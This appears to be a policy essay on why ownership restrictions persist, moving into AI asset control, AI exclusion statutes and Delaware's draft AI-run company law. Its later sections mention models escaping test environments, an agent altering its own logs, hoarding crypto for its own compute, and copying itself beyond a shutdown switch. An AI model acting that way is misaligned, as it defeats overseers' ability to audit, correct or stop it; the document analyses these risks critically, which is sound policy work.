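Suppose a restriction on competition costs 10,000 customers $10 each and earns ten firms an extra $10,000 each. The customers lose $100,000 in total, the same amount the firms gain. But no customer will spend a day lobbying over $10, while any of the firms might hire a lawyer to protect $10,000.

The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, including members who did not contribute, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A few firms with a lot at stake can overcome this more easily than thousands of customers. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler drew on Olson when he concluded that producers usually organise better than the public.

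Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. In return, they give politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. He also argued that an industry might prefer a barrier against newcomers to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. Ownership restrictions are barriers of this kind, and they exclude some of the newcomers with the most money.

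His theory predicts that a restriction will last while its beneficiaries are better organised than the people it hurts. He tested a related prediction by studying when American states first licensed 11 occupations. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was larger and more concentrated in cities, because its members would have more votes and could organise more easily. All nine statistically significant results went the way he expected, but more than half of his results were not significant. The licensing of veterinarians provided some evidence about organised opposition. Their main customers were livestock farmers, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later.

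*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman 1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model. The more a group takes from everyone else, the more opposition it provokes, and the more it must spend to quiet that opposition. The group therefore settles for less than it would take if it faced no opposition. The model predicts that restrictions will include concessions, such as the bank law's exemption for industrial loan companies (ILCs) and the looser guideline on foreign equity in airlines.

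The interest-group theory explains some of the seven cases well. Lawyers are organised, they dominate the bodies that write the law firm rule, and the cost to each client is small. Small banks also succeeded in defending branching limits for a long time, and Kroszner and Strahan found that the limits lasted longer in states where small banks were stronger. But the theory explains broadcasting much less well, because the protected industry has asked for more foreign investment.

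The repealed rules also had organised beneficiaries. Investment banks were rich and few, so they were well placed to defend their separation from commercial banks, but they came to favour repeal before Congress enacted it.

Mahoney and Thelen suggest in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* why groups change sides on a rule. When a rule's meaning or enforcement is uncertain, it is less clear who gains from it, and people's preferences may change with how it is applied. How many people benefit from a rule at first may therefore matter less than whether they still benefit decades later. Banks of all sizes still oppose letting commercial companies own banks, but large and small banks disagreed about the limits on interstate banking.

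Critics have also found Stigler's general claim too strong. ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses in his article. Peltzman later took a less absolute position. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that he accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still hurt small competitors. A rule can therefore have both sincere and self-interested supporters.

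### Moral and commercial allies

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how the two kinds of supporter help each other. Baptists want a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it removes their competition for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers have money at stake in keeping it. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, concluded that full-scale deregulation would be rare while both groups supported a rule.

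The theory predicts that a restriction is weakest when it has lost either kind of supporter. The airline rule had both, since unions wanted to protect jobs and the Defense Department worried about its reserve fleet. Banks and consumer groups have signed the same letter against letting commercial companies own banks. Lawyers who might lose business and people worried about clients both support the rule for law firms. By contrast, the separation of banks from securities firms had lost most of its commercial support by 1999, and the abuses of the 1920s had faded from memory.

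The broadcasting rule had a public justification but little commercial support. It still lasted, perhaps because companies could ask for a waiver instead of repeal.

Public reasons should be treated carefully as evidence, because people with money at stake also use them. Noll and Owen note in *What Makes Reform Happen* that participants in regulatory disputes typically present their own interests as matters of fairness and efficiency. An airline may invoke national security because it fears a competitor. It is more useful to know whether people with nothing to gain, such as military planners, accept the argument. Even then, officials' priorities can change. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an account of Yandle's theory based on its author's time in government, finds that different administrations favour very different moral arguments.

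Yandle also asks what might break the alliance. New technology can leave protected firms stuck with rules that now hold them back. The alliance may also break when people move, costs change unexpectedly, or new research shows voters that a rule helps them less than they thought. In banking, one of his examples of technological change, electronic money transfers, together with interest rates above what banks could legally pay, made the old regulations obsolete.

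American aviation shows how this can end one rule but not another from the same statute. The 1938 law that set the current foreign ownership limit also let the Civil Aeronautics Board decide which airlines could fly which routes. Existing airlines profited from both rules, but that was evidently not enough to save the route controls. In 1978 Congress began to phase out the controls on routes and fares, but it kept the ownership limit. Yandle attributes airline deregulation to energy prices, population shifts, new aircraft and changes in how airlines used their equipment, along with widely reported research on these changes. None of these weakened the military's reason for wanting American owners.

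### How many bodies must agree

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argues that policies are more stable when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when the members of each are more united.

He measures stability by the set of alternatives that could defeat the existing policy. Suppose the current foreign ownership limit is 25 percent. One chamber of a legislature would accept any limit from 30 to 49 percent, and the other any limit from 40 to 60. They can agree only on a limit between 40 and 49 percent. If the second chamber instead insists on at least 50 percent, both want to raise the limit but no figure satisfies both, so it stays at 25. Adding a third chamber with the same views as the first would not change either outcome.

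Tsebelis's theory predicts that a restriction will last longer if more bodies with different views must approve its repeal. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much difference this could make.

Three independent bodies must all agree to repeal a restriction, and each favours repeal in 30 percent of years. The chance that all three favour it in a given year is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent

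The chance that they agree at least once in 30 years is:

1 − (1 − 0.027)^30 ≈ 0.56, or 56 percent

Repeal within 30 years would be almost certain if a single body could decide it. Requiring three bodies to agree makes repeal much less likely, but the restriction still has a less than even chance of lasting the full 30 years.

Treating the bodies' positions as independent, both of each other and from year to year, is unrealistic. The bodies influence each other and respond to the same elections, lobbyists and crises. If all three always took the same side, they would favour repeal in 30 percent of years, and repeal would again be almost certain within 30 years. Each body's position also tends to persist from one year to the next. If each took a position at random at the start and never changed it, the chance of repeal would be only 2.7 percent over the whole 30 years. The calculation also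 assumes that repeal follows as soon as all three bodies favour it, whereas in Tsebelis's theory agreement makes change possible but does not guarantee it.

The number of veto players doesn't distinguish the rules that lasted from those that didn't. Most of the seven rules depended on the same House, Senate and presidency, although the parties and people in them changed. The law firm rule and the interstate banking limits both left decisions to dozens of states. Reciprocal laws helped interstate banking spread from state to state, but after Arizona's law firm reform, California and several other states restricted their lawyers' dealings with investor-owned firms. Having many veto players protects a rule better if one body's consent doesn't make the next more likely to agree.

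### How a rule can change while its text stays the same

Veto players can protect a rule's text without protecting its effect. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that many American welfare programmes had come to protect people less, although Congress had not formally cut them. Other scholars had seen that opponents had repealed few programmes and concluded that the programmes were mostly stable.

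One of his examples resembles the workarounds investors use. A 1974 federal law on employee benefits exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time. Employers then moved to such plans, partly to escape state rules and partly to avoid sharing medical costs with other firms. To keep the exemption, they only had to stop Congress from changing the law.

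Hacker calls this "drift", meaning that a policy's effect changes because circumstances change and nobody updates it. He distinguishes it from conversion, in which people use an existing policy for a new purpose, and from layering, in which they add new rules without removing the old ones. His fourth category is formal revision, which includes repeal. Mahoney and Thelen use nearly the same categories but use the term "displacement" for removing old rules and replacing them.

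They disagree about when each kind of change is likely:

| Situation | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to amend, with much room for interpretation | Conversion | Drift |
| Hard to amend, with little room for interpretation | Drift | Layering |
| Easy to amend, with much room for interpretation | Revision | Conversion |
| Easy to amend, with little room for interpretation | Layering | Displacement |

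Hacker reasons that people who cannot change a law will try to reinterpret it. Mahoney and Thelen reply that those who can block an amendment may also be able to block a new interpretation.

The ownership cases support both arguments. The Federal Reserve reinterpreted "engaged principally" while Congress was deadlocked, as Hacker would expect, and the securities firms' lawsuits mostly failed to stop it. The Department of Transportation tried to reinterpret "actual control" too, but gave up because opponents had enough support in Congress. The outcome depended on whether the rule's defenders could stop the regulator as well as the legislature.

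The utility law, to which Congress added exemptions long before repealing it, is closer to Mahoney and Thelen's prediction of layering.

A regulator with room to interpret a rule can also strengthen it. Mahoney and Thelen describe how officials, civil rights groups and courts turned a weak American law against job discrimination into one of the strongest in the world. The Civil Aeronautics Board similarly strengthened a rule, on a smaller scale, with its actual-control test.

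These theories qualify the idea that more veto players make a restriction safer. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view that governments with many veto players are better at keeping commitments but worse at adapting to new circumstances. An ownership restriction needs both commitment and adaptation. If Congress had been unable to amend the Bank Holding Company Act, companies could have kept using the gaps that Congress closed, and the separation of banking from commerce might not have survived even with the Act still in force.

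### What a workaround leaves to fight for

A lawful substitute can protect a rule by reducing what its opponents would gain from repeal. The following illustration uses invented values. Suppose owning a business would be worth 100 to an investor. A workaround yields 70 but costs 10 to set up, so it is worth 60. Repeal would now add only 40:

100 − (70 − 10) = 40

Suppose also that a campaign for repeal costs 30 and has a 50 percent chance of success. Without the workaround, the investor's expected gain from the campaign is 50, so it is worth the cost. With the workaround, the expected gain is only 20, so the investor would rather live with the rule.

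This could explain why KLM sold its Northwest shares once it had an alliance, and why investors in law firms may prefer management services organizations (MSOs) to campaigning for repeal in dozens of states. But all three repealed restrictions also had some kind of substitute. The illustration also leaves out the rule's defenders, who may likewise have less to gain from keeping it.

If a restriction earns its beneficiaries 50 and competition from a workaround takes away 40, they have only 10 left to defend. Whether this makes repeal more or less likely depends on which side's stake falls faster and on who gets the money from the workaround.

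Many of the substitutes used under the lasting restrictions pay the protected group. Lawyers sell shares in their MSOs to investors, American airlines share revenue with foreign partners, and banks earn money by issuing loans for online lenders. By contrast, securities subsidiaries owned by banks competed with investment banks, money market funds competed with small banks for savings, and independent power plants competed with utilities' own plants. These competing substitutes gave the protected groups less reason to defend the old rules.

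This distinction fits the cases better than asking whether a substitute exists, but it was drawn after the outcomes were known. ILCs are a clear exception, because they compete with ordinary banks for deposits and loans. So far, banks have tried to close the exemption rather than give up on the separation, as investment banks eventually did.

### Weak pressure, inertia and natural ownership

The lasting restrictions may have survived because few people wanted to remove them. GAO's 2019 interviews offer some support for this explanation for airlines, but not for the earlier downturns when airlines needed money. The explanation also fits poorly with the carmakers' long pursuit of ILCs and the sums investors have paid for shares in MSOs.

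Still, the repealed rules may have faced stronger pressure than the ones that lasted. Large banks across the country wanted to expand into other states, while private equity's interest in American law firms is fairly recent. The premiums paid for exempt businesses can't settle the comparison, because nobody can observe them where exemptions are rare or the terms are private.

Congress had to act repeatedly to keep the bank law working, and it acted in 2006 to defend the airline rule. These actions count against inertia as the reason the two laws lasted, though the World Economic Forum explains the airline restrictions that way and inertia might account for other old laws.

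Inertia also protected the rules that were eventually repealed. The separation of banks and securities firms lasted 66 years, and the utility law lasted 70. By comparison, the Bank Holding Company Act is 70 years old, and the law firm rule in its present form is only 43. In 1998, the year before its repeal, the separation of banks and securities firms would have looked like a lasting restriction too. Congress or the courts may yet end some of the restrictions that remain.

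*The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), by the law professor Henry Hansmann, offers a different explanation for why lawyers own law firms. Hansmann argues that a business tends to belong to whichever group can own it at the lowest total cost, including the costs of making decisions together and of dealing with everyone who is not an owner. Lawyers in the same firm often do similar work and have similar interests, so they can agree fairly easily. They can also judge each other's work better than an outside investor could, and a traditional law firm needs little capital. On this view, lawyers would own most law firms even without a ban on outside owners.

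If Hansmann is right, the survival of lawyer-owned firms is weak evidence that the ban works. His argument would also help explain why the ban has lasted, because a rule that forbids something few people want is easy to keep. The argument fits a partnership of corporate lawyers better than a personal injury firm that spends heavily on advertising and software. Investors have concentrated on personal injury firms both in Arizona and in the market for MSOs. The ban probably has little effect on ownership in some parts of the profession and a large effect in others.

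We can't tell from Arizona how large each part is, because the state attracted firms that already wanted investors. A better test would compare similar firms before and after a whole country lifted its ban, and count how many sold shares to outsiders. Hansmann's argument doesn't explain why the other three restrictions lasted. Airlines, for example, need a lot of capital, and foreign investors have repeatedly offered it.

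### What seven chosen cases cannot prove

Seven cases are too few to separate six possible causes, especially when several of them occur together. Tsebelis writes that when comparisons of countries use a small number of similar cases, the relevant variables will "overdetermine" any outcome, meaning that several explanations fit it equally well. For example, one scholar blamed the breakdown of democracy in Chile on its presidential system, while another blamed the way Chileans elected their presidents.

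A pattern across seven cases could arise by chance. Suppose a feature has no effect on survival and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case. The chance that it matches all seven outcomes, or all but one, is 8 in 128, or about 6 percent. With six such features, the chance that at least one matches this well is about 32 percent.

In the table, united beneficiaries and a renewed public reason each match the outcomes with one exception, if "Partly" counts as present for the public reason but not for the beneficiaries. The chance that two or more irrelevant features would match this well is about 5 percent, but that figure overstates the evidence because it assumes that the features are unrelated and doesn't account for the choice of what counts as "Partly". Anyone who scores the features today also knows which rules survived, and may be too quick to decide that a repealed rule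 had lost its public reason.

The cases are also related, since three of the seven concern banks, and Congress played a part in six. The 1999 law that allowed banks and securities firms to share an owner also closed the thrift route to commercial companies, so those two outcomes came partly from the same negotiation.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison, because they are all well-known rules with long histories. It leaves out restrictions that legislatures repealed after a few years, or proposed but never passed. Tsebelis notes that a larger sample does not remove this kind of bias if it still includes only cases that came to exist. A stronger study would list every ownership restriction in force in an early year, score each one using only documents from that year, and then follow them all forward, including those that disappeared with little notice.

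## What the law now says about AI systems owning and controlling assets

An AI system cannot own anything under American law, because the law does not treat it as a person. This bar covers every kind of asset, whereas a foreign investor who may not buy an airline can still buy a hotel. But very few laws stop a person or company from letting an AI system manage what they own. Four states have passed AI exclusion statutes, which declare that AI systems are not legal persons, but these barely restrict such arrangements. Delaware officials have drafted a bill for a new kind of company that would hold property in its own name while an AI agent manages it.

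### Title, control and benefit

Legal title is a claim to an asset that courts will enforce, and benefit means getting the proceeds. One person often has title, benefit and control, but in a trust the trustee holds title and makes the decisions, while the beneficiary gets the income.

An AI agent is software that acts towards a goal without a person directing each step. One called Luna runs Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the agent chooses stock, sets prices and hires the staff. Luna can't own the stock or the takings, which belong to the business behind the shop. An owner generally needs no special permission to let software make these decisions. If the agent orders too many candles, the business has to pay for them, because a court would normally treat the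 order as the business's own.

Cryptocurrency lets an owner give up more control than that. Anyone who has a crypto wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet, and the network that processes the payment doesn't check who or what is using the key. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent $10,000 in cryptocurrency and the only copy of the key. The developer probably still holds title, and a court could order him to hand the money to a creditor, but he couldn't obey unless the agent made the transfer.

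An AI system has no legal right to profits either, but it may be able to decide how to spend them. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary on the exclusion statutes, points out that an agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them. If the developer's agent earns money by trading and spends it all renting more computers for itself, the developer has legal title to the wallet but receives none of the money.

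The table applies the three terms to these cases and to two kinds of company.

| Arrangement | Title | Day-to-day control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent runs a shop | The business | The agent, until the business steps in | The business's owners |
| AI agent has the only key to a wallet | Probably the person who funded it | The agent | Whoever the agent pays |
| Company with no members, run by an AI system | The company | The AI system | No owner has a claim |
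| Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) | The company | The AI agent | Its single member |

### What the exclusion statutes forbid

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Idaho passed the first statute denying legal personhood to AI systems. The statute also denies it to environmental entities, inanimate objects and animals. AI was almost an afterthought, since the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

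Some later bills have the same origin. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later a state legislator introduced a bill to deny legal status to nonhuman entities, including AI, atmospheric gases and the weather, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use the same list of 11 categories and copy definitions from Utah's law.

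Since 2025, legislators have also written bills specifically about AI. AI Frontiers describes bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would define AI systems as "non-sentient entities" and bar them from, among other things, marrying, owning property, holding corporate office and bearing responsibility for harm.

| State | Status in 2026 | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood |
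| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Denies personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Denies personhood |
| Tennessee | Law by September | Denies personhood |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March | Denies personhood |
| Washington, South Carolina | Pending | Deny personhood |
| Missouri | Pending | One text denies personhood, another also bars owning property and holding corporate office |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Pending | Also bars owning property and holding corporate office |
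| Wisconsin (AB 959) | Introduced, not enacted | Also bars owning property and holding corporate office |

The Regulatory Review lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but in September AI Frontiers counted it among four enacted laws. The bill probably passed between the two articles. AI Frontiers did not include Oklahoma's bill in the four.

The enacted laws change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. They mainly affect judges, who in the American system can develop the law through their decisions. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, describes legal personhood as "a flexible and political concept" and predicts that judges will face the question of extending it to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) warns that judges could extend it by analogy from cases on the rights of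 business corporations. In the four states with exclusion statutes, a judge would first have to overcome the statute. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case is pending.

None of this prevents a human owner from delegating control. AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws don't address whether something that is not a legal person can run a corporation. Suppose a Utah company lets an AI agent make every payment from its bank account. The company is a legal person and owns the money, so the agent doesn't need to be recognised as a legal person.

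A ban on owning property, like the one in the Ohio and Missouri bills, would not affect the Utah arrangement either, because the agent owns nothing. The ban on holding corporate office would stop a company from naming an AI system as its manager, but the company could still appoint a human manager who approves whatever the system recommends. To prevent that, the law would need something like the actual-control test for airlines, which depends on who really controls the company, not just on who is named in the documents.

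The bills may still do what some of their sponsors want. Oklahoma's sponsor said his would stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". If an AI system can't be legally responsible, a court must look for a responsible person or company. An exclusion statute serves that purpose better than it addresses the fear that AI systems will accumulate wealth. AI Frontiers suggests that a narrower ban, such as one on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, would address that fear more directly. But it would disrupt much ordinary business if it covered software acting for a human owner.

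### A company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) may let an AI system run a business that no human owns. An LLC's owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts, and they can arrange its management largely as they like through a contract called an operating agreement.

The law professor Shawn Bayern developed the best-known version of the argument. A founder sets up an LLC and transfers, say, $1 million to it. The operating agreement requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. The founder then resigns as the only member without naming a successor. If the company survives, it still owns the $1 million and can make contracts, but no human owns the company or has a claim to its profits.

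The argument is weakest on whether the company would survive. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, so the operating agreement would have to override that rule, and critics doubt that courts would allow it. In a 2023 essay in Science, Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais claimed more cautiously that several states have no law that plainly rules out a company run entirely by AI (summarised in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). A court could still find that the law rules out such a company.

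A founder can avoid most of this uncertainty by remaining a member and never intervening. The AI system then has the same control in practice, although a creditor, an heir or the founder's own change of mind could end it. Exclusion statutes don't obviously stop either arrangement, because the legal person in both is the company.

### Why one state's law can matter in the others

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, such as who may manage it and what its managers owe its owners. A company formed in Delaware can therefore operate mainly in Ohio but follow Delaware's rules on directors.

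Suppose Delaware allowed an AI agent to manage a company, and that company bought a warehouse in Idaho. Idaho's exclusion statute might not apply, since the buyer was a company. If somebody disputed the agent's authority to manage the company, an Idaho court would normally apply Delaware law. That rule doesn't cover harm to outsiders, so Idaho law would probably still apply if a fire at the warehouse spread to a neighbour's house.

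In most industries, a company formed in a permissive state can operate across the country. Arizona's investor-owned law firms don't have this advantage, because each state decides who may practise law there.

The doctrine is a general practice with exceptions. A court may refuse to apply another state's law if the result would violate its own state's strong public policy, and a legislature can write rules for every company that does business in the state. If Ohio banned AI systems from holding corporate office, its courts would have to decide whether the ban covered companies formed in Delaware. Congress could also set one rule for all states.

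### Who owns, manages and profits from a Delaware AIC

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create a type of company called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a supervised trial to test it. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, drafted the legislation, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*.

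Under the draft, an AIC owns its assets and the AI agent manages its business, though press accounts often describe the agent as the owner. The draft defines the agent as a "person" only when referring to the company's manager. Each AIC has exactly one member, who has the right to its profits and to any assets left when it closes. The agent can decide to pay profits to the member but has no claim to them.

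The member can change how the agent works, and it can dissolve the company at any time. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. Only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. The member also owes the company duties of loyalty and care, so it can't simply treat the company's money as its own.

Under the draft, an AIC dissolves if it has no member, and the operating agreement can't change that. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC, which rules out a chain of them.

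During the trial, the member must be a company or other entity organised in Delaware. It may name an individual to act for it, and the AIC's registered agent must have that person's contact details. But no clause in the draft requires a human to approve what the AI agent does, or to take over if the member's own managers leave every decision to software.

### Capital and the liability shield

The member must put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and keep it that way. The AIC must be viable, have sufficient capital for its line of business, and be able to pay its debts on time. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State will set, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets.

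Suppose the minimum is $200,000. An AIC has $300,000 in cash, $500,000 in stock and equipment, and $500,000 in debts. Its assets of $800,000 exceed the required $700,000, and it has enough cash. The member could take out just under $100,000 before the company fell below the limit.

Now suppose the member has taken nothing out, and the agent makes a mistake that costs a supplier $5 million. The company owes $5.5 million and has $800,000. If the supplier ranks equally with the other creditors, it will recover about 15 cents on the dollar. The member isn't liable for the rest merely because it owns the company. If the company had enough capital when the mistake happened, the supplier also can't argue that the company was only the member's tool or that the agent was acting for the member.

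Despite this protection, the draft makes the member liable if it used the company for fraud or for a "willful violation of law", or if it let the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. The draft defines a willful violation to include cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member can also be liable under other law for its own conduct, so the supplier might sue it for carelessly choosing a dangerous agent.

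Two clauses seem to conflict. One requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce that duty. In the example, the company would need at least $4.9 million more to meet the test again, so the supplier could apparently make the member pay almost the whole loss. But another clause protects the member from liability for the company's debts, including "by way of contribution", when that liability would arise only from being a member. A court might limit the duty to ordinary business needs, or might hold that it still applies after a disaster. How much the bill protects members depends on which reading is right, and the legislature could easily clarify this.

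### Records and the sandbox

The draft requires the AI agent to document every action in a signed record. It also presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training and abilities, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. These presumptions fill a gap, because much of a company's legal exposure depends on what its people knew and intended, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a briefing by the Canadian law firm Fasken. Fasken adds that it is uncertain how they would work in practice.

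Accounts of the proposal mention two other safeguards that the June draft does not require. State Representative Krista Griffith said an attorney would review the logs, and Fasken describes limits encoded in the agent that it must check before acting. The committee that runs the trial could add such conditions.

The trial would take place in a regulatory sandbox, like Utah's trial for law firms. A committee would decide whom to admit. Its ten voting members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission. The committee normally has 30 days to decide on an application. It can exempt the applicant from particular laws and licensing requirements if the responsible agency agrees. Applicants can't appeal its decisions in court.

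An AIC in the sandbox may deal only with companies and other entities, not with individuals. It must tell them in advance that it is a temporary test, that the state does not endorse it and that its owner has a liability shield. The ban on dealing with individuals keeps consumers out of direct contracts with AICs, but it doesn't protect people who never chose to deal with one, such as a business's customers when an AIC loses their data.

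The sandbox closes 30 months after it starts, each test may last up to 24 months, and the act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The state has up to six months to start the sandbox. If it takes all six, the sandbox closes just as the act expires, and the committee's final report isn't due for another six months. Legislators might therefore have to decide on an extension before seeing the final report, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the trial would give them "a full record" for their decision.

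Banking is the only business the draft excludes. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) says the exclusion covers financial services, which would be much broader. It also reports that the subcommittee behind the draft hopes to admit financial technology companies, along with education and healthcare businesses. An AIC could apparently invest its own money in shares or cryptocurrency if its statement of purpose allowed it.

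### The case for the AIC and the case against it

Nay is the chief executive of Norm AI, which builds software for legal work, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that a ban on AI-run businesses would fail because the technology already makes them possible. They write that without a legal home in the United States, these businesses would move offshore and onto "anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". An AIC would give injured parties a defendant with money, and would give officials records to inspect and a company they can shut down.

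The gap in this argument is that the sandbox is voluntary, so it would supervise only the companies that apply. A developer that wants to avoid courts would have no reason to disclose its AI agent, set aside capital or let officials read its logs. Ordinary companies that already use AI agents could also carry on without applying. The trial might still teach regulators something useful, but mainly about cautious businesses.

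Delaware has financial reasons too. Companies incorporated there pay more than $2 billion a year in fees and taxes, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been competing for that business. Fasken reports that the Secretary of State has cited revenue from AICs as part of the rationale. Lawrence Cunningham, director of a centre on corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore" the idea, given how many companies form there.

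Critics ask what an AIC adds apart from protection for its owner. The law professor David Hoffman called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". Another law professor, Andrew Baker, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models.

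Owners of ordinary companies already have limited liability, so the bigger change is that an AIC has no human manager. In an ordinary company, a manager who breaks the law can lose their job or reputation, or go to prison. Fasken describes critics' concern that an AI manager faces none of this, so deterrence depends more on the money at stake. If an AIC's capital is small compared with the harm it could cause, the member has an incentive to take risks that others will partly pay for. Fasken asks whether the state should also require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. Either would help, and an insurer would have its own reasons to inspect the agent.

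The records may also be less reliable than supporters hope. In 2026, AI companies disclosed dozens of incidents of models misbehaving, including some in which models escaped test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, replied in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that those incidents involved technical sandboxes, while Delaware's sandbox is a set of rules. The distinction is fair, but the rules depend on technical evidence. Fasken points out that an agent able to alter its own logs could influence the evidence regulators use to judge it.

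### Comer's letter and the bill's prospects

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on October 26. Comer was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also feared regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use a state's AI rules to keep out competitors.

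Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", and set a deadline of November 9. Part of his complaint was about secrecy. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez had announced a public-private partnership led by Norm AI, but her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying the company or what agreements it had with the state. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm AI $10,000 for consulting in September. The draft would also exempt companies' sandbox submissions from Delaware's freedom of information law.

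Meyer dismissed the letter as election politics and said he would wait "till the political winds die down". Comer's power over the matter is about to shrink, because Democrats take control of the House on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Congressional interest may continue, since Burns, a Democrat, shares the concern about liability. Burns also worries that Congress might one day take over corporate law from the states, which would end Delaware's main advantage.

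Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft on November 19 and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Griffith said in October that the state's AI Commission still had questions about it. Legislators could consider it when they return in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, so a minority in either house could block it.

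### The dispute over AI personhood

A Delaware AIC would not make its AI agent an owner, but some scholars argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that people don't share, which would put them in conflict with humans and could lead to catastrophic violence. They argue that giving these systems legal rights could make people safer. In a simple version of this argument, AI Frontiers says that a system that owns money has something to lose, so a court could fine it or cut off its access to computing power.

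Property also gives an AI system more means to do harm. AI Frontiers accepts that a powerful system might use property and contracts to gather wealth and political influence at everyone else's expense, though it adds that the system might do so without legal rights. Whether ownership makes people safer depends partly on whether courts can reach the assets. A fine is a much stronger threat to a system whose money is in an American bank than to one that alone has the key to a crypto wallet. Safety also depends on whether the system changes its behaviour to avoid losses, which nobody has shown for an AI owner.

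AI Frontiers concludes that exclusion laws are premature and suggests testing narrow forms of legal status on a small scale. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes such forms easier to imagine by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up. A legislature could, for example, make an AI system answerable for damage without letting it vote or marry. The Delaware trial would be a weak test of Salib and Goldstein's idea, because the member, not the AI agent, loses money when an AIC does harm.

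Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for current AI systems as unjustified and disastrous. They argue that human-like rights require a certain kind of consciousness, and that today's systems are unlikely to have any consciousness. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, so Hoel and Aguirre also examine what would happen if AI systems operated as legal persons in the same way, and link this to losing control of AI. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, expects companies, individuals and AI systems themselves to push for AI personhood soon.

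Hoel and Aguirre recommend control by natural persons, registration and readable decisions. These recommendations go further than the exclusion statutes, which do not address control. Delaware's draft includes registration and record-keeping but gives daily control to the AI agent.

Several prominent people in AI safety also fear that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law would still allow a shutdown. They argue that even if an AI system had something like a right to continued existence, the government could require a switch that suspends the system and saves its state, because courts already balance one party's rights against the protection of others. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because an agent that controls money could pay to run copies of itself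 on computers the switch doesn't reach, whether or not it legally owned the money.

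## Whether limits on AI asset authority share those features

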